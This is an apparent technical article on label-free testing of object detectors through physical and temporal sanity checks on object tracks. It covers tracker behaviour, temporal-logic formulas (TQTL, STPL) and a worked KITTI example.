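# Checking object detectors without labels: physical and temporal sanity conditions on object tracks

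## What a sanity condition is and why a violation is evidence of an error

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars, traffic cameras and many robots use object detectors. Engineers usually measure a detector's quality by comparing its output with labels that people have drawn by hand. They can also test it without labels by running it on a video and checking whether its output could describe a real scene. Cars do not vanish from an open road, and a cyclist does not turn into a pedestrian for a tenth of a second. If the output shows events like these, something has probably gone wrong, and a program can find them without knowing what was really in front of the camera.

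### What a detector returns and how engineers score it

For each object, the detector returns a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object in the image), a class such as car or cyclist, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Users choose a threshold and discard detections that score below it. Most detectors process each video frame independently.

Comparing frames also requires the time of each frame and an identity number that links a box in one frame to a box in the next. Detections that share a number form a track. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use this format in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. In one of their street sequences, object 2 in the frame at 0.04 seconds is a cyclist with confidence 0.57. They assigned the numbers in that sequence by hand, but a separate program, the tracker, normally does this.

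Ground truth is the trusted record, usually made by people, of what each frame contains. An evaluation program compares a detector's boxes with the ground-truth boxes by computing their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a ground-truth box passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

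Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its mean over all classes is called mAP. Stricter versions also average over several overlap thresholds. *STORM* (2025), a paper on finding and tracking an object from a single example image, uses ten, from 0.50 to 0.95.

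All of this needs labels. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, estimate that each box takes 7 seconds of human work or costs 3.6 US cents. At those rates, labelling the training part of Berkeley DeepDrive, which has 70,000 street images and 1.29 million boxes, would take about 2,500 hours or cost $46,000. Several of them work for the company Voxel51 and they argue for automatic labelling, so they may have a reason to overstate the cost, but they took their price from one of the cheapest services. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) cites industry prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per box. The 7-second estimate is also consistent with measurements by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Their paid annotators took between 6.3 and 11.6 seconds per box, depending on the dataset, excluding the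 time spent finding the objects and agreeing on their class.

Labeling one hour of video at ten frames per second, with ten objects in each frame, requires 360,000 boxes. At 7 seconds per box, that takes 700 hours, though software that interpolates boxes between frames can reduce this.

Even expensive labels can be incomplete. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators review KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, and estimated that the original labels miss 41.5% of the visible objects. That figure includes regions that KITTI's creators deliberately marked as "don't care", and most of the missing objects are small or ambiguous. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the missing boxes amount to only 2.4% of the original count. The labels for large, clear objects are therefore fairly complete, but a detector can still be penalized for finding a distant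 pedestrian whom the original annotators overlooked.

### Errors that show only over time

Average precision treats a video as a set of separate images. Suppose a car is in view for 100 frames and the detector finds it in 90. Recall for that car is 0.9 whether the ten misses are scattered or consecutive. At ten frames per second, ten consecutive misses leave the vehicle's planning software with no detection of that car for one second.

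In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) ran Mask R-CNN, then a leading detector, on two street images taken 0.03 seconds apart. It found three of the four people in each image, so its scores were identical, but it missed a woman in one and a man in the other. For each pair of adjacent frames, they also measured the share of objects visible in both that the detector either found in both frames or missed in both. This share ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% across several detectors and videos. Even at 97.1%, the detector finds about three in every hundred objects in one frame but misses them in the other, although the two frames look alike to a person.

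Position has the same problem. If a box sits 20 pixels to the right of the car in one frame and 20 pixels to the left in the next, the overlap is 0.67 both times and both detections count as correct, yet the box has jumped 40 pixels relative to the car. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) attribute this to overlap not measuring the direction of the error, in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*.

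These jumps matter because other software computes speeds from the boxes. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows flickering boxes that cause a tracker to estimate the wrong velocity, and shaking boxes around a stationary vehicle that cause a forecast that the vehicle will merge into traffic.

It is less clear how closely steadiness and accuracy are related in general. Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two among detectors that place boxes in three dimensions, and *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) gives several pairs of models for detecting lane lines and other map elements in which the one with the higher mAP flickers more. But in Tung and colleagues' measurements, the more accurate family of detectors was also the more consistent. Better detectors may well flicker less on the whole, but one cannot tell from a particular detector's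 mAP whether its misses are isolated or come in runs. Flicker also remains a problem. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for running detectors on small devices, includes a remedy for "detector flicker", in which the confidence for a visible object drops below the threshold for a frame or so.

Looking for low confidence instead would miss some errors. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors while they run, notes that detectors make wrong predictions with high confidence and that an object the detector misses may leave no box to carry a confidence score. A track can still show the miss if the detector found the object before and after.

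### Sanity conditions and where the idea comes from

A sanity condition is a property that correct tracks must have because of how objects behave and how cameras form images. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used the phrase in a March 2019 account from USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. In his example, someone who sees a car in one frame of a video expects to see it nearby in the next. Deshmukh wanted a perception algorithm to meet this expectation, among others, before deployment.

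A program can't test whether an object is "nearby" until someone defines "nearby" with a number. A check is a sanity condition with its thresholds filled in, and a violation is a place in the tracks where the check fails. The project outline *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives an example whose numbers don't come from physics. If the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it should still report that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next 5 frames. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was.

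Checks fall into three types. Existence checks flag objects that vanish in open view or appear from nowhere. Class checks flag objects that change from one class to another. Geometry and motion checks flag boxes whose size, position or speed no real object could produce.

The formal line of work began in 2018, when Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a language for stating requirements on detected objects over time. Existing logics could express requirements on a vehicle's behaviour, such as keeping its distance, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that these logics could not directly express requirements on what the detector reports. A patent text on TQTL, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, describes a monitor that scores a detector's results against such requirements.

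*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) applied TQTL to two detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and proposed it as a quality measure that works without ground truth. Deshmukh was a co-author, and the USC account describes this study. TQTL has no operations on image regions, so it cannot express that one box covers part of another or that an object must not "teleport" from frame to frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added those operations in 2022 and named the result Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL).

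Other researchers developed similar checks without using a formal logic. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) uses the expected agreement between nearby frames to estimate which detections are false. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), the developer supplies an identifier for each output, the attributes that should stay the same, and a time T. No object should then appear or disappear for less than T seconds. Chen and colleagues measured gaps and jitter in tracks, assuming only that real objects move smoothly and do not flicker in and out of existence.

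### From a violation to an error

Every check relies on the same reasoning. If the scene has some property and the tracks describe the scene accurately, then the tracks have that property too. If the tracks lack it, then either the scene lacks it, the tracks are inaccurate, or both.

Suppose a car's track ends at frame 50 and a new track starts at frame 54 in nearly the same place. The detector may have missed the car for three frames. Or the detector may have found it every time, but the tracker failed to connect the boxes and gave the car a new number. Or a van may have driven between the car and the camera, in which case both programs worked correctly and the property (a car in open view stays in view) did not apply to those frames. The detector, the tracker and the scene are the three possible causes of any violation, and the check alone cannot distinguish between them.

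Most of this literature assumes that the tracker is reliable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracking algorithm has given every object a unique number across all frames. They say that relaxing this assumption for the conditions that depend on it would require probabilistic reasoning, which they do not attempt. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) guarantees its check for changes of class only if the tracker's predicted position for an object always stays within a known distance of the true one, which is a demanding assumption on a crowded pavement.

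The scene can cause a violation in less obvious ways than a passing van. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' conditions is that a car's box should overlap its own earlier position by at least 10% of the area for at least 3 frames. They present this as a requirement that the camera's frame rate be high enough for the condition to hold. If the camera is slow and a car crosses close by, even perfect detections would violate it.

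How much a violation is worth as evidence depends on how often it turns up when the detector has made no error. In terms of odds:

odds of a detector error, given a violation = odds beforehand × P(violation, given an error) / P(violation, given no error)

Some properties are exact constraints. A car cannot be in two places at once, so correct detections never violate this constraint, and a violation proves that the detector made an error unless the tracker caused it. Other properties are regularities with exceptions. An object's box usually grows as the object approaches, but a bus's box narrows when the bus turns from side-on to head-on, and an approaching car's box can shrink as the car moves out of the frame.

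A violation is stronger evidence of an error when fewer correct tracks violate the check. Suppose a detector gets an object's size badly wrong in 2% of tracks, and a check on box growth catches half of those. If 1% of correct tracks also violate the check, about 51% of violations come from detector errors. If only 0.1% do, the figure is 91%, even though the detector makes the same errors.

Constraints that are exact for objects also tend to be only approximate for their boxes. Two pedestrian boxes that overlap heavily could be one person detected twice, or two people walking one behind the other. A car reflected in a shop window is one object that appears twice in the image. The USC Viterbi account treats the rule that an object cannot appear and disappear from one frame to the next as a basic law of physics. That is reasonable for the object itself, but for its image the rule is only a regularity,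 which is often broken by occlusion (one object hiding another).

Satisfying the sanity conditions does not show that a detector is correct. A detector that returns no boxes passes every check of the form "for every detected object, ...", and a truck that the detector calls a car in every frame passes every check on class. Tung and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a detector that misses everything in both images and is 0% accurate and 100% consistent. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude from their measures any objects that the detector never finds, because those objects have no track to assess.

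A track can also pass a sanity check because the tracker has compensated for the detector's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that a well-built tracker hides its detector's instability, because trackers are designed to tolerate noisy detections. The remedy in *Albireo* keeps a confirmed object's track going through up to two consecutive missed detections. If a check for vanishing objects runs on the tracks after such a step, it will find no gap even where the detector missed the object twice in a row.

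## Linking detections into tracks

A check that compares an object with itself a moment earlier depends on the tracker's identity numbers being correct. In the most common design, tracking by detection, the tracker links the detector's boxes across frames. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) starts with SORT, a simple tracker from 2016, and adds later refinements one at a time to see which help. The refinements keep SORT's basic loop.

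### How a tracker works

For each new frame, the tracker first predicts where the box of every existing track should now be. SORT uses a Kalman filter, a procedure that estimates the box's centre, size and shape, how fast they are changing, and how uncertain these estimates are. For one coordinate, the prediction is:

predicted position = last estimate + velocity × time since the last frame

Once the tracker has matched the track to a new detection, the filter corrects the prediction:

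new estimate = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

Here K = p / (p + r), where p is the variance of the prediction and r is the variance of the detector's measurements. Noisy detections make r large and K close to 0, so the estimate stays near the prediction. As the detections become more precise, K approaches 1 and the estimate moves toward them.

Trackers predict where an object will be next because its box can move far between frames. In the KITTI sequence discussed below, one pedestrian's box moves so far between two frames that its old and new positions overlap by only 0.44. Shifting the old box by its previous movement (17 pixels right and 2 down) raises the overlap to 0.64, which makes the link much safer. When the camera moves, everything in the image shifts, so many trackers also estimate the camera's motion and correct for it.

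Next the tracker scores every pairing of a predicted box with a new detection. SORT scores them by overlap alone. Other trackers also use a network to turn the image inside each box into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and compare these lists.

The tracker then chooses among the pairings. Suppose track A overlaps detection 1 by 0.8 and detection 2 by 0.7, while track B overlaps detection 1 by 0.7 and does not overlap detection 2. Taking the best pair first would match A to detection 1 and leave B unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm, which SORT uses, finds the set of pairs with the best total score, so it matches A to detection 2 and B to detection 1. The tracker rejects any pair that scores below a threshold.

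A confident detection that matches no track starts a new one, which stays provisional until the tracker has matched it in a few frames. If a confirmed track has no matching detection, the tracker keeps predicting the track's position for a while, then closes the track if no detection matches it. In Yang and colleagues' final version, a track needs two frames to be confirmed, and the tracker searches for a lost object for one second. Doubling the search time made hardly any difference.

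### Current trackers and their identity switches

DeepSORT added appearance to SORT. ByteTrack added another round of matching, in which tracks without a confident detection can be matched to low-confidence ones. BoT-SORT added a correction for camera motion. Hybrid-SORT and BoostTrack, both from 2024, refine the scoring. TrackTrack is more recent, and *FC-Track* (2026) uses it as a baseline. MOTR, MeMOTR and DualMOT belong to a separate family that detects and links objects in one network.

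All of them make identity switches, in which a number passes to a different object or an object's number changes. The table gives counts on three public datasets. MOT17 shows pedestrians in streets and shopping centres, MOT20 shows dense crowds, and DanceTrack shows groups of dancers who look alike.

| Tracker | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FC-Track | 837 | – | – |
| DiffMOT | 2,583 | 1,665 | 1,970 |
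| TrackSSM | 3,531 | 2,015 | 1,961 |
| MOTR | – | – | 2,383 |
| MeMOTR (two versions) | – | – | 1,477 and 1,115 |
| CO-MOT | – | – | 1,254 |
| DualMOT | – | – | 770 |

The figures for DiffMOT and TrackSSM come from *PlugTrack* (2025), which reduces them by 5% to 24% when it blends the trackers' learned motion predictions with those of a Kalman filter. The figures for the last four trackers come from *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026).

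These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how much video they cover. DanceTrack's test set has 35 videos, so DualMOT averages 22 switches per video and MOTR averages 68. The training videos average about 1,045 frames and 8,700 labelled boxes. If the test videos are similar, DualMOT makes about one switch per 400 boxes, and MOTR about one per 130.

Road traffic is probably easier to track than dancers in similar clothes, but none of these is a driving dataset, so the counts can't serve as an error rate for a vehicle's tracker. An engineer can get a usable rate by labelling identities in a short stretch of their own video and counting the switches. This is worth doing before running any checks, because if the tracker switches identities more often than the detector makes the error a check targets, tracking errors could account for most of the violations.

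The headline scores for trackers are a poor substitute for a count of identity switches. MOTA, an older score, adds up missed objects, false detections and identity errors. *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) notes that it therefore reflects detection more than lasting identity. HOTA, now the usual main score, takes the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy (how well the tracker keeps identities) and averages it over several overlap thresholds. Even HOTA can improve while switches become more common. When *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* applied its method to the tracker SambaMOTR on DanceTrack, HOTA rose, but so did switches, from 1,936 to 1,995. HOTA accounts for how long each wrong identity lasts, which a count of switches ignores. But the count matters more for checks that compare neighbouring frames, because the moment of the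 switch is when a false violation can occur.

### Re-linking a six-frame sequence

Hekmatnejad and colleagues test most of their conditions on six frames from KITTI, using boxes from the detector SqueezeDet. They note that the identity numbers do not track some objects correctly. In every frame, the numbers start at 1 and increase from left to right in the order of the boxes' left edges, so whenever the detector misses an object, the number of every object to its right drops by one.

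Frame 0 contains a car (1), a cyclist (2), a pedestrian whose box lies entirely inside the cyclist's (3), and another pedestrian on the right (4). In frame 1 the detector misses the inner pedestrian, so the right-hand pedestrian becomes number 3. Judging by the coordinates, this is almost certainly the same person. The box spans 861 to 954 horizontally and 133 to 329 vertically in frame 0, and 877 to 972 by 136 to 330 in frame 1. The two boxes share 77 × 193 = 14,861 square pixels and together cover 21,797, so their overlap, the shared area divided by the total, is 0.68.

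In frame 3 the detector finds the inner pedestrian again, and that pedestrian gets number 3 back. If we followed the numbers, pedestrian 3 would have moved 361 pixels to the left in one frame, from a centre at 956 to one at 595. A pedestrian with the new number 5 stands where number 3 was in the previous frame, and the overlap between their boxes is 0.63.

Matching boxes by number therefore produces two apparent violations: pedestrian 4 vanishes after frame 0, and pedestrian 3 jumps across the image. Linking the boxes by overlap instead removes both. The next table shows the re-linked objects, with the original number and the detector's class in each frame.

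| Object | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car on the left | 1, car | 1, car | 1, car | 1, car | 1, car | 1, car |
| Cyclist | 2, cyclist | 2, cyclist | 2, pedestrian | 2, cyclist | missing | 2, cyclist |
| Inner pedestrian | 3, pedestrian | missing | missing | 3, pedestrian | 2, pedestrian | 3, pedestrian |
| Right-hand pedestrian | 4, pedestrian | 3, pedestrian | 3, pedestrian | 5, pedestrian | missing | missing |

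Re-linking also separates class changes caused by misclassification from those caused by the numbering. Number 2 changes class four times in the original data. In frame 2, the box that the detector labels a pedestrian is 213 pixels wide, about as wide as the cyclist's boxes before and after it (206 and 212), so the detector probably misclassified the cyclist. In frame 4, number 2's box is only 107 pixels wide and overlaps the inner pedestrian's previous box by 0.82. The detector missed the cyclist in that frame, and number 2 was assigned to the inner pedestrian instead. Two of the four class changes are therefore artefacts of the numbering.

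One link in the table is less certain than it looks. In frame 3 the detector also reports a car, number 4, in almost the same place as the right-hand pedestrian. The car's box overlaps the pedestrian's previous box by 0.65, slightly more than the 0.63 for the pedestrian's own frame-3 box. A tracker that ignored class and compared only with the last position would therefore link the pedestrian to the car, replacing a false jump with a false class change. A tracker that predicted the next position would avoid this. If the frame-2 box repeats its movement from frame 1 to frame 2, its overlap is 0.56 with the pedestrian and 0.50 with the car. Whichever box is linked, the detector has probably put two boxes with different classes on one person, and this error is visible only while the extra box remains in the data.

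Wrong track numbers can hide violations as well as create them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested a condition on objects that leave view on the right and come back. They found that the mixed-up numbers kept its precondition from holding in relevant cases, so the sequence passed.

Re-linking is risky too, because it would hide a genuine jump if another object happened to be in the right place. In this sequence, a coincidence is unlikely because the class and rough size of the boxes agree with their positions. With five nearly identical cars in a queue, the evidence against a coincidence would be much weaker.

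### When the tracker hides the error

The re-linking above worked because the numbers came from a poor method that allowed jumps. With a normal tracker, a jump would rarely reach the check.

If the detector misplaces a car's box by 300 pixels for one frame, SORT has no detection to match near the predicted position, so it leaves the track unmatched. If the misplaced detection has high confidence, SORT also opens a provisional track for it. In the next frame the detector places the box correctly again, the old track resumes, and the tracker discards the provisional one. The finished tracks contain a one-frame gap but no jump, or no trace of the error at all if the tracker fills gaps with predicted positions.

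Testing whether tracks are smooth is circular when the tracker built them by assuming that objects move smoothly. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that receives detections from YOLO and identity numbers from a tracker in the SORT family. One of its checks requires an object's box to share at least 30% of its area with the same object's box in the previous frame. If a tracker links successive boxes only when their overlap is at least 0.3, this check cannot fail, because the shared area is then at least 30% of either box. Trackers that compare boxes with a predicted position or use appearance allow some failures, but far fewer than the detector's own output would.

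Linking by class causes the same problem. If the tracker links cars only to cars, and the detector labels a car as a truck for one frame, the tracker produces a car track with a one-frame gap and a truck track that lasts one frame. Neither track changes class, so a check for class changes misses the error. A check on existence might still catch it but would report it as the wrong kind of error, and gap-filling or a minimum track length could remove even that evidence.

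Several refinements that improve trackers make them worse for testing detectors. The provisional stage removes objects that appear for a single frame, which a check for objects appearing from nowhere should find. Occlusion-aware initialization does not open a track where a new box heavily overlaps an existing one, so it could have suppressed the extra car in the KITTI sequence. The Kalman filter smooths a shaking box if the tracker outputs the filter's estimates instead of the detections. Interpolation fills gaps in the tracks afterwards, and Yang and colleagues found that it raised HOTA on MOT17 from 69.4 to between 70.2 and 70.8, depending on the method. It is useful for producing the best tracks, but not for measuring how often the detector missed a pedestrian, because it hides those misses.

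It is safest to take only the links from the tracker and run the checks on the raw detections. For every frame of a track, the record should hold the detector's own box, class and confidence, or a note that there was no detection. Predicted and interpolated boxes should be marked as such. The record should also include the detections that the tracker discarded. The tracker should link boxes regardless of class, because otherwise the tracks will contain almost no class changes for a class check to detect.

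The check can catch a jump only if the tracker links the boxes at both ends of it, so using raw boxes isn't enough. One option is to let the tracker link boxes over a larger distance than the check allows. For example, if the check flags movements of more than 50 pixels, the tracker has to accept links well beyond 50. This causes more identity switches, and so more false alarms.

Another option is to link by appearance and ignore position. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can work when objects look different from one another. On MOT17, appearance alone gave a HOTA of 68.5 and position alone gave 68.6. On the more crowded MOT20, appearance gave 65.0 and position 68.3. The gap was much larger on DanceTrack, where appearance gave 31.6 and position 60.2. Yang and colleagues also trained the appearance network on labelled identities from each dataset, which partly defeats the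 purpose of checking without labels. For people on an ordinary street, appearance could still provide links that do not assume smooth movement, but identical white vans would be harder to link this way.

### Checking without identity numbers

Conditions can also be written without persistent numbers. In STPL, the logic introduced in the previous section, a condition would normally refer to a later object with the same number. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose referring instead to a later object of the same class whose box intersects the original object's box. In the KITTI sequence, this correctly connects the right-hand pedestrian in frame 2 to number 5 in frame 3 rather than to the distant number 3.

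The two versions are not equivalent. Hekmatnejad and colleagues argue that, at a high enough frame rate, objects that satisfy the numbered version will also satisfy the intersection version. But the intersection version also connects boxes that belong to different objects. In frame 2 the detector labels the cyclist a pedestrian, and in frame 3 the inner pedestrian's box lies within the area that the cyclist's box covered. A monitor would treat the two as the same pedestrian, whose width seemed to shrink from 213 pixels to 108 in one frame. Such false connections would be common in a crowd.

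This method can't find large jumps either, because a box that has moved far enough no longer overlaps its old position. It also can't find class changes if it requires linked boxes to have the same class. Dropping that requirement lets it find them, but also links a cyclist to every pedestrian whose box overlaps the cyclist's.

The check also adds computation, because the monitor has to store when the original object was detected, retrieve the old box and compute intersections. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' upper bound on running time includes the number of objects per frame raised to the power of the number of objects the condition refers to. With ten objects per frame, a condition about two of them involves up to 100 combinations, and a condition about three involves up to 1,000. Operations on regions multiply this by a large constant that depends on image resolution.

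The extra computation seems manageable for simple conditions. With ten objects in view, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured 0.63 milliseconds per frame for the check on shared area and 0.54 for a check that an object had existed in the previous frame. Both checks still used identity numbers, so these times don't directly test working without them, but they suggest that computing a few intersections takes little time. False connections are a more serious problem than the extra computation.

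### Networks that do their own tracking

MOTR and its successors have no separate linking step. The network carries an internal representation of each object, called a track query, from one frame to the next, and outputs boxes with identities attached. A driving network can work the same way. All the usual checks apply to its output, but a violation can only be attributed to the network as a whole, since there is no separate detector.

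To narrow down the cause of a violation, an engineer can discard the network's identity numbers, link its boxes again by overlap or appearance, and repeat the check. If the violation disappears, the network probably detected the objects but assigned them the wrong identities. If it remains, the boxes or classes may be wrong.

Missed objects are harder to identify, because the network may use its memory of earlier frames to output a box for an object it can't detect in the current one. That may be desirable for driving, but it hides a gap in the detections, as a tracker's predictions do. Where the software allows it, clearing the memory before each frame and comparing the results would show how much the network depends on memory. The comparison is imperfect, since a network trained to use memory may perform unusually badly without it.

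*The generator is the tracker* (2026) replaces both the detector and the tracker with an image-generating model that paints each object the same colour throughout the video. A program could draw boxes around the coloured regions and check those. On DanceTrack, the model's association accuracy is 44.1, higher than MOTR's, but its detection accuracy is only 37.6, compared with about 80 for specialised trackers. Checks on its output would probably reveal many more missing objects than swapped identities. Its overall HOTA is 40.3, against 62 to 70 for modern specialised trackers, so it's not yet a practical replacement.

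Some driving networks might output only a steering command or a planned path, which leaves no object tracks to check. Running a separate detector on the same video would test only that detector. An engineer could train a small additional network to recover boxes from the driving network's internal activity and check those, but a violation might then come from the additional network. Without access to the internals, the engineer can check only the output, for example by testing whether the planned path swings from side to side while the road ahead stays the same. However, a network that missed a pedestrian could still plan a steady path and pass this check.

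## Writing a check as a formula and evaluating it

After linking detections into tracks, an engineer has to write each sanity condition precisely enough for a program to evaluate. "The detector's confidence in an object should not suddenly collapse" doesn't specify how large a drop counts, how quickly it has to happen or which objects it covers. TQTL and STPL have operators for specifying these details. The formulas are short, but it's easy to write one that passes on bad data, and at least one published formula does.

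### Objects instead of signals

The logics that came before TQTL, chiefly Signal Temporal Logic (STL) and Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), describe signals, which are quantities with one value at each moment, such as a car's speed. A typical requirement is "the speed stays below 30 for the next five seconds."

A detector's output doesn't fit this format because the number of objects keeps changing. In the six KITTI frames from the previous section, the detector returns 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that an engineer could define a signal for each property of each object if the number of objects were fixed, but that this doesn't give a monitor for an arbitrary number of objects. Reserving 100 slots for objects would not help much, because an empty slot would still need a confidence value, and a value of 0 would violate every lower limit. A condition on pairs of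 objects would also need 4,950 clauses, one for each pair of slots. STL and MTL also can't compare an object in one frame with an object in another.

TQTL uses variables that stand for objects. "For every object" then covers however many objects a frame contains.

### Building a formula

The smallest piece of a formula is a comparison such as P(id) > 0.6, where id stands for an object and P(id) for its confidence. Putting ∀id ("for every object") in front extends the comparison to all objects in a frame, and □ ("always") extends it to the current frame and all later ones:

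□ ∀id. P(id) > 0.6

If ◇ ("eventually") replaced □, the formula would require only one frame in which every object has confidence above 0.6. If ∃ ("there exists") replaced ∀ instead, it would require at least one object with confidence above 0.6 in every frame.

To detect a drop in confidence, the formula has to compare two frames. This is the job of the freeze operator, written @x, which stores the current frame under the name x:

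□ ∀id₁@x. ○ ∀id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ⇒ P(id₂) ≥ 0.9 × P(id₁))

The monitor takes each object in a frame, calls it id₁ and stores the frame. The symbol ○ ("next") moves the evaluation to the following frame. If an object in that frame has the same number as id₁, its confidence must be at least 90% of the earlier value. In the KITTI frames, object 2 has confidence 0.75 in frame 0, so it needs at least 0.675 in frame 1. Its confidence there is 0.57, so the check fails.

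Without @x, the check would pass every time. In STPL, P(id₁) means the confidence in the stored frame if the formula has stored one, and otherwise the confidence in the frame the monitor has reached. After ○, P(id₁) and P(id₂) would therefore refer to the same frame, and the formula would compare an object's confidence with 90% of itself.

The stored frame also provides a clock. STPL writes the time elapsed since frame x as τ − x, so the check can cover two seconds instead of one frame:

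□ ∀id₁@x. □ ∀id₂. ((id₁ = id₂ ∧ τ − x ≤ 2) ⇒ P(id₂) ≥ 0.9 × P(id₁))

Hekmatnejad and colleagues write almost the same condition using "eventually". Their formula picks out an object whose confidence falls below 90% of its earlier value at some point within two seconds, but does not count the drop if the camera's frame rate falls below 10 frames per second in the first second. The two forms are interchangeable because "always A" means the same as "not eventually not A".

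They consider this version too strict, since later scores are compared with any brief peak in confidence. Suppose a car scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three frames. The last score is 29% below the peak but only 9% below the first score. Their relaxed version starts the comparison only from objects that were absent from the previous frame, so this car passes.

Two details of the definitions cause trouble in practice. First, "next" is false in the last frame of a recording, which has no next frame, so a formula of the form "always, for every object, next ..." fails on any recording that ends with an object in view. A "weak next", which is true in the last frame, fixes this, and the one-frame check above has to use it. Second, a comparison involving an object missing from the frame counts as false, so "not (confidence above 0.6)" is true of an object that isn't there.

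### Scoring a formula

A true-or-false answer does not distinguish a confidence of 0.59 from one of 0.05. TQTL, as Dokhanchi and colleagues defined it, instead gives each formula a number that is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails.

| Expression | Value |
| --- | --- |
| P(id) > 0.6 | P(id) − 0.6 |
| not A | −A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
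| A ⇒ B (if A, then B) | the larger of −A and B |
| for every object, A | minimum over the objects in the frame |
| there exists an object with A | maximum over the objects in the frame |
| always A | minimum over this frame and all later ones |
| eventually A | maximum over this frame and all later ones |

In frame 1, car 1 scores 0.88 − 0.6 = +0.28, object 2 scores 0.57 − 0.6 = −0.03 and object 3 scores 0.64 − 0.6 = +0.04. "For every object" takes the minimum, −0.03, so the frame fails. The same calculation for all six frames gives:

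| | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest object score | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Always, from here on | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Eventually, from here on | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

The value for the whole recording is the value at frame 0. "Always" fails by 0.03, and "eventually" holds because both objects in frame 4 have confidence of at least 0.80.

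A test of an object's class has no margin, so it counts as +∞ if true and −∞ if false. The condition "if the object is a cyclist, its confidence is above 0.6" applies only to cyclists, so every car correctly scores +∞ and does not affect the minimum.

These scores are useful for sorting violations by size, but the minimum reflects only the worst moment, so a recording with one bad frame can score the same as a recording with a hundred. It is better to keep the value for every frame. The scores also mix units. If one part of a formula has a margin of 0.28 in confidence and another has a margin of 12 pixels, the minimum is 0.28, even though the confidence did not necessarily come closer to failing.

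### Adding regions

STPL treats a bounding box as a set of pixels, written σ(id), and can form the intersection (⊓), union (⊔) or complement of such sets. A formula can then test whether the result is empty or compare its area with another area. The condition that two boxes share at least 30% of the first one's area becomes:

Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(id₁))

STPL can also combine an object's boxes over time. Its "spatial always" is the intersection of the boxes across frames, and its "spatial eventually" is their union. For car 1, the intersection over all six frames is 155 pixels wide and 112 high, so some part of the image lies inside the car's box throughout. The right-hand pedestrian moves faster. After re-linking, the boxes in frames 0 to 3 share only a strip 16 pixels wide, and at that speed they would have shared nothing after one more frame. Requiring the boxes in all frames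 to share a region is therefore quite different from requiring a box in every frame, and it suits moving objects only over a few frames.

Unlike TQTL formulas, STPL formulas so far evaluate only to true or false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave a numerical version to future work, so an engineer who wants to know how far an overlap falls short of 30% has to compute the difference separately.

### Formulas that pass for the wrong reason

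PerceMon's smoothness check is the 30% overlap condition from the previous section. Balakrishnan and colleagues state it correctly in English but print this formula, with "overlap" standing for the shared area divided by the area of the current box:

∀id₁@f₁. previous ∃id₂@f₂. (id₁ = id₂ ⇒ overlap ≥ 0.3)

The formula is true if the previous frame contains some object such that, if it has the same number as the current object, their boxes overlap. But an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose object 3 has jumped across the image and the previous frame also contained object 1. Their numbers don't match, so the statement is true of object 1, and the formula holds despite the jump.

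This formula is always true when the previous frame has two or more objects, so it catches a jump only when the jumping object was alone in that frame. It is false when the previous frame was empty, so a newly arrived object counts as a violation. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since the software could still implement the English sentence correctly.

The corrected formula replaces "there exists" with "for every":

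∀id₁@f₁. previous ∀id₂@f₂. (id₁ = id₂ ⇒ overlap ≥ 0.3)

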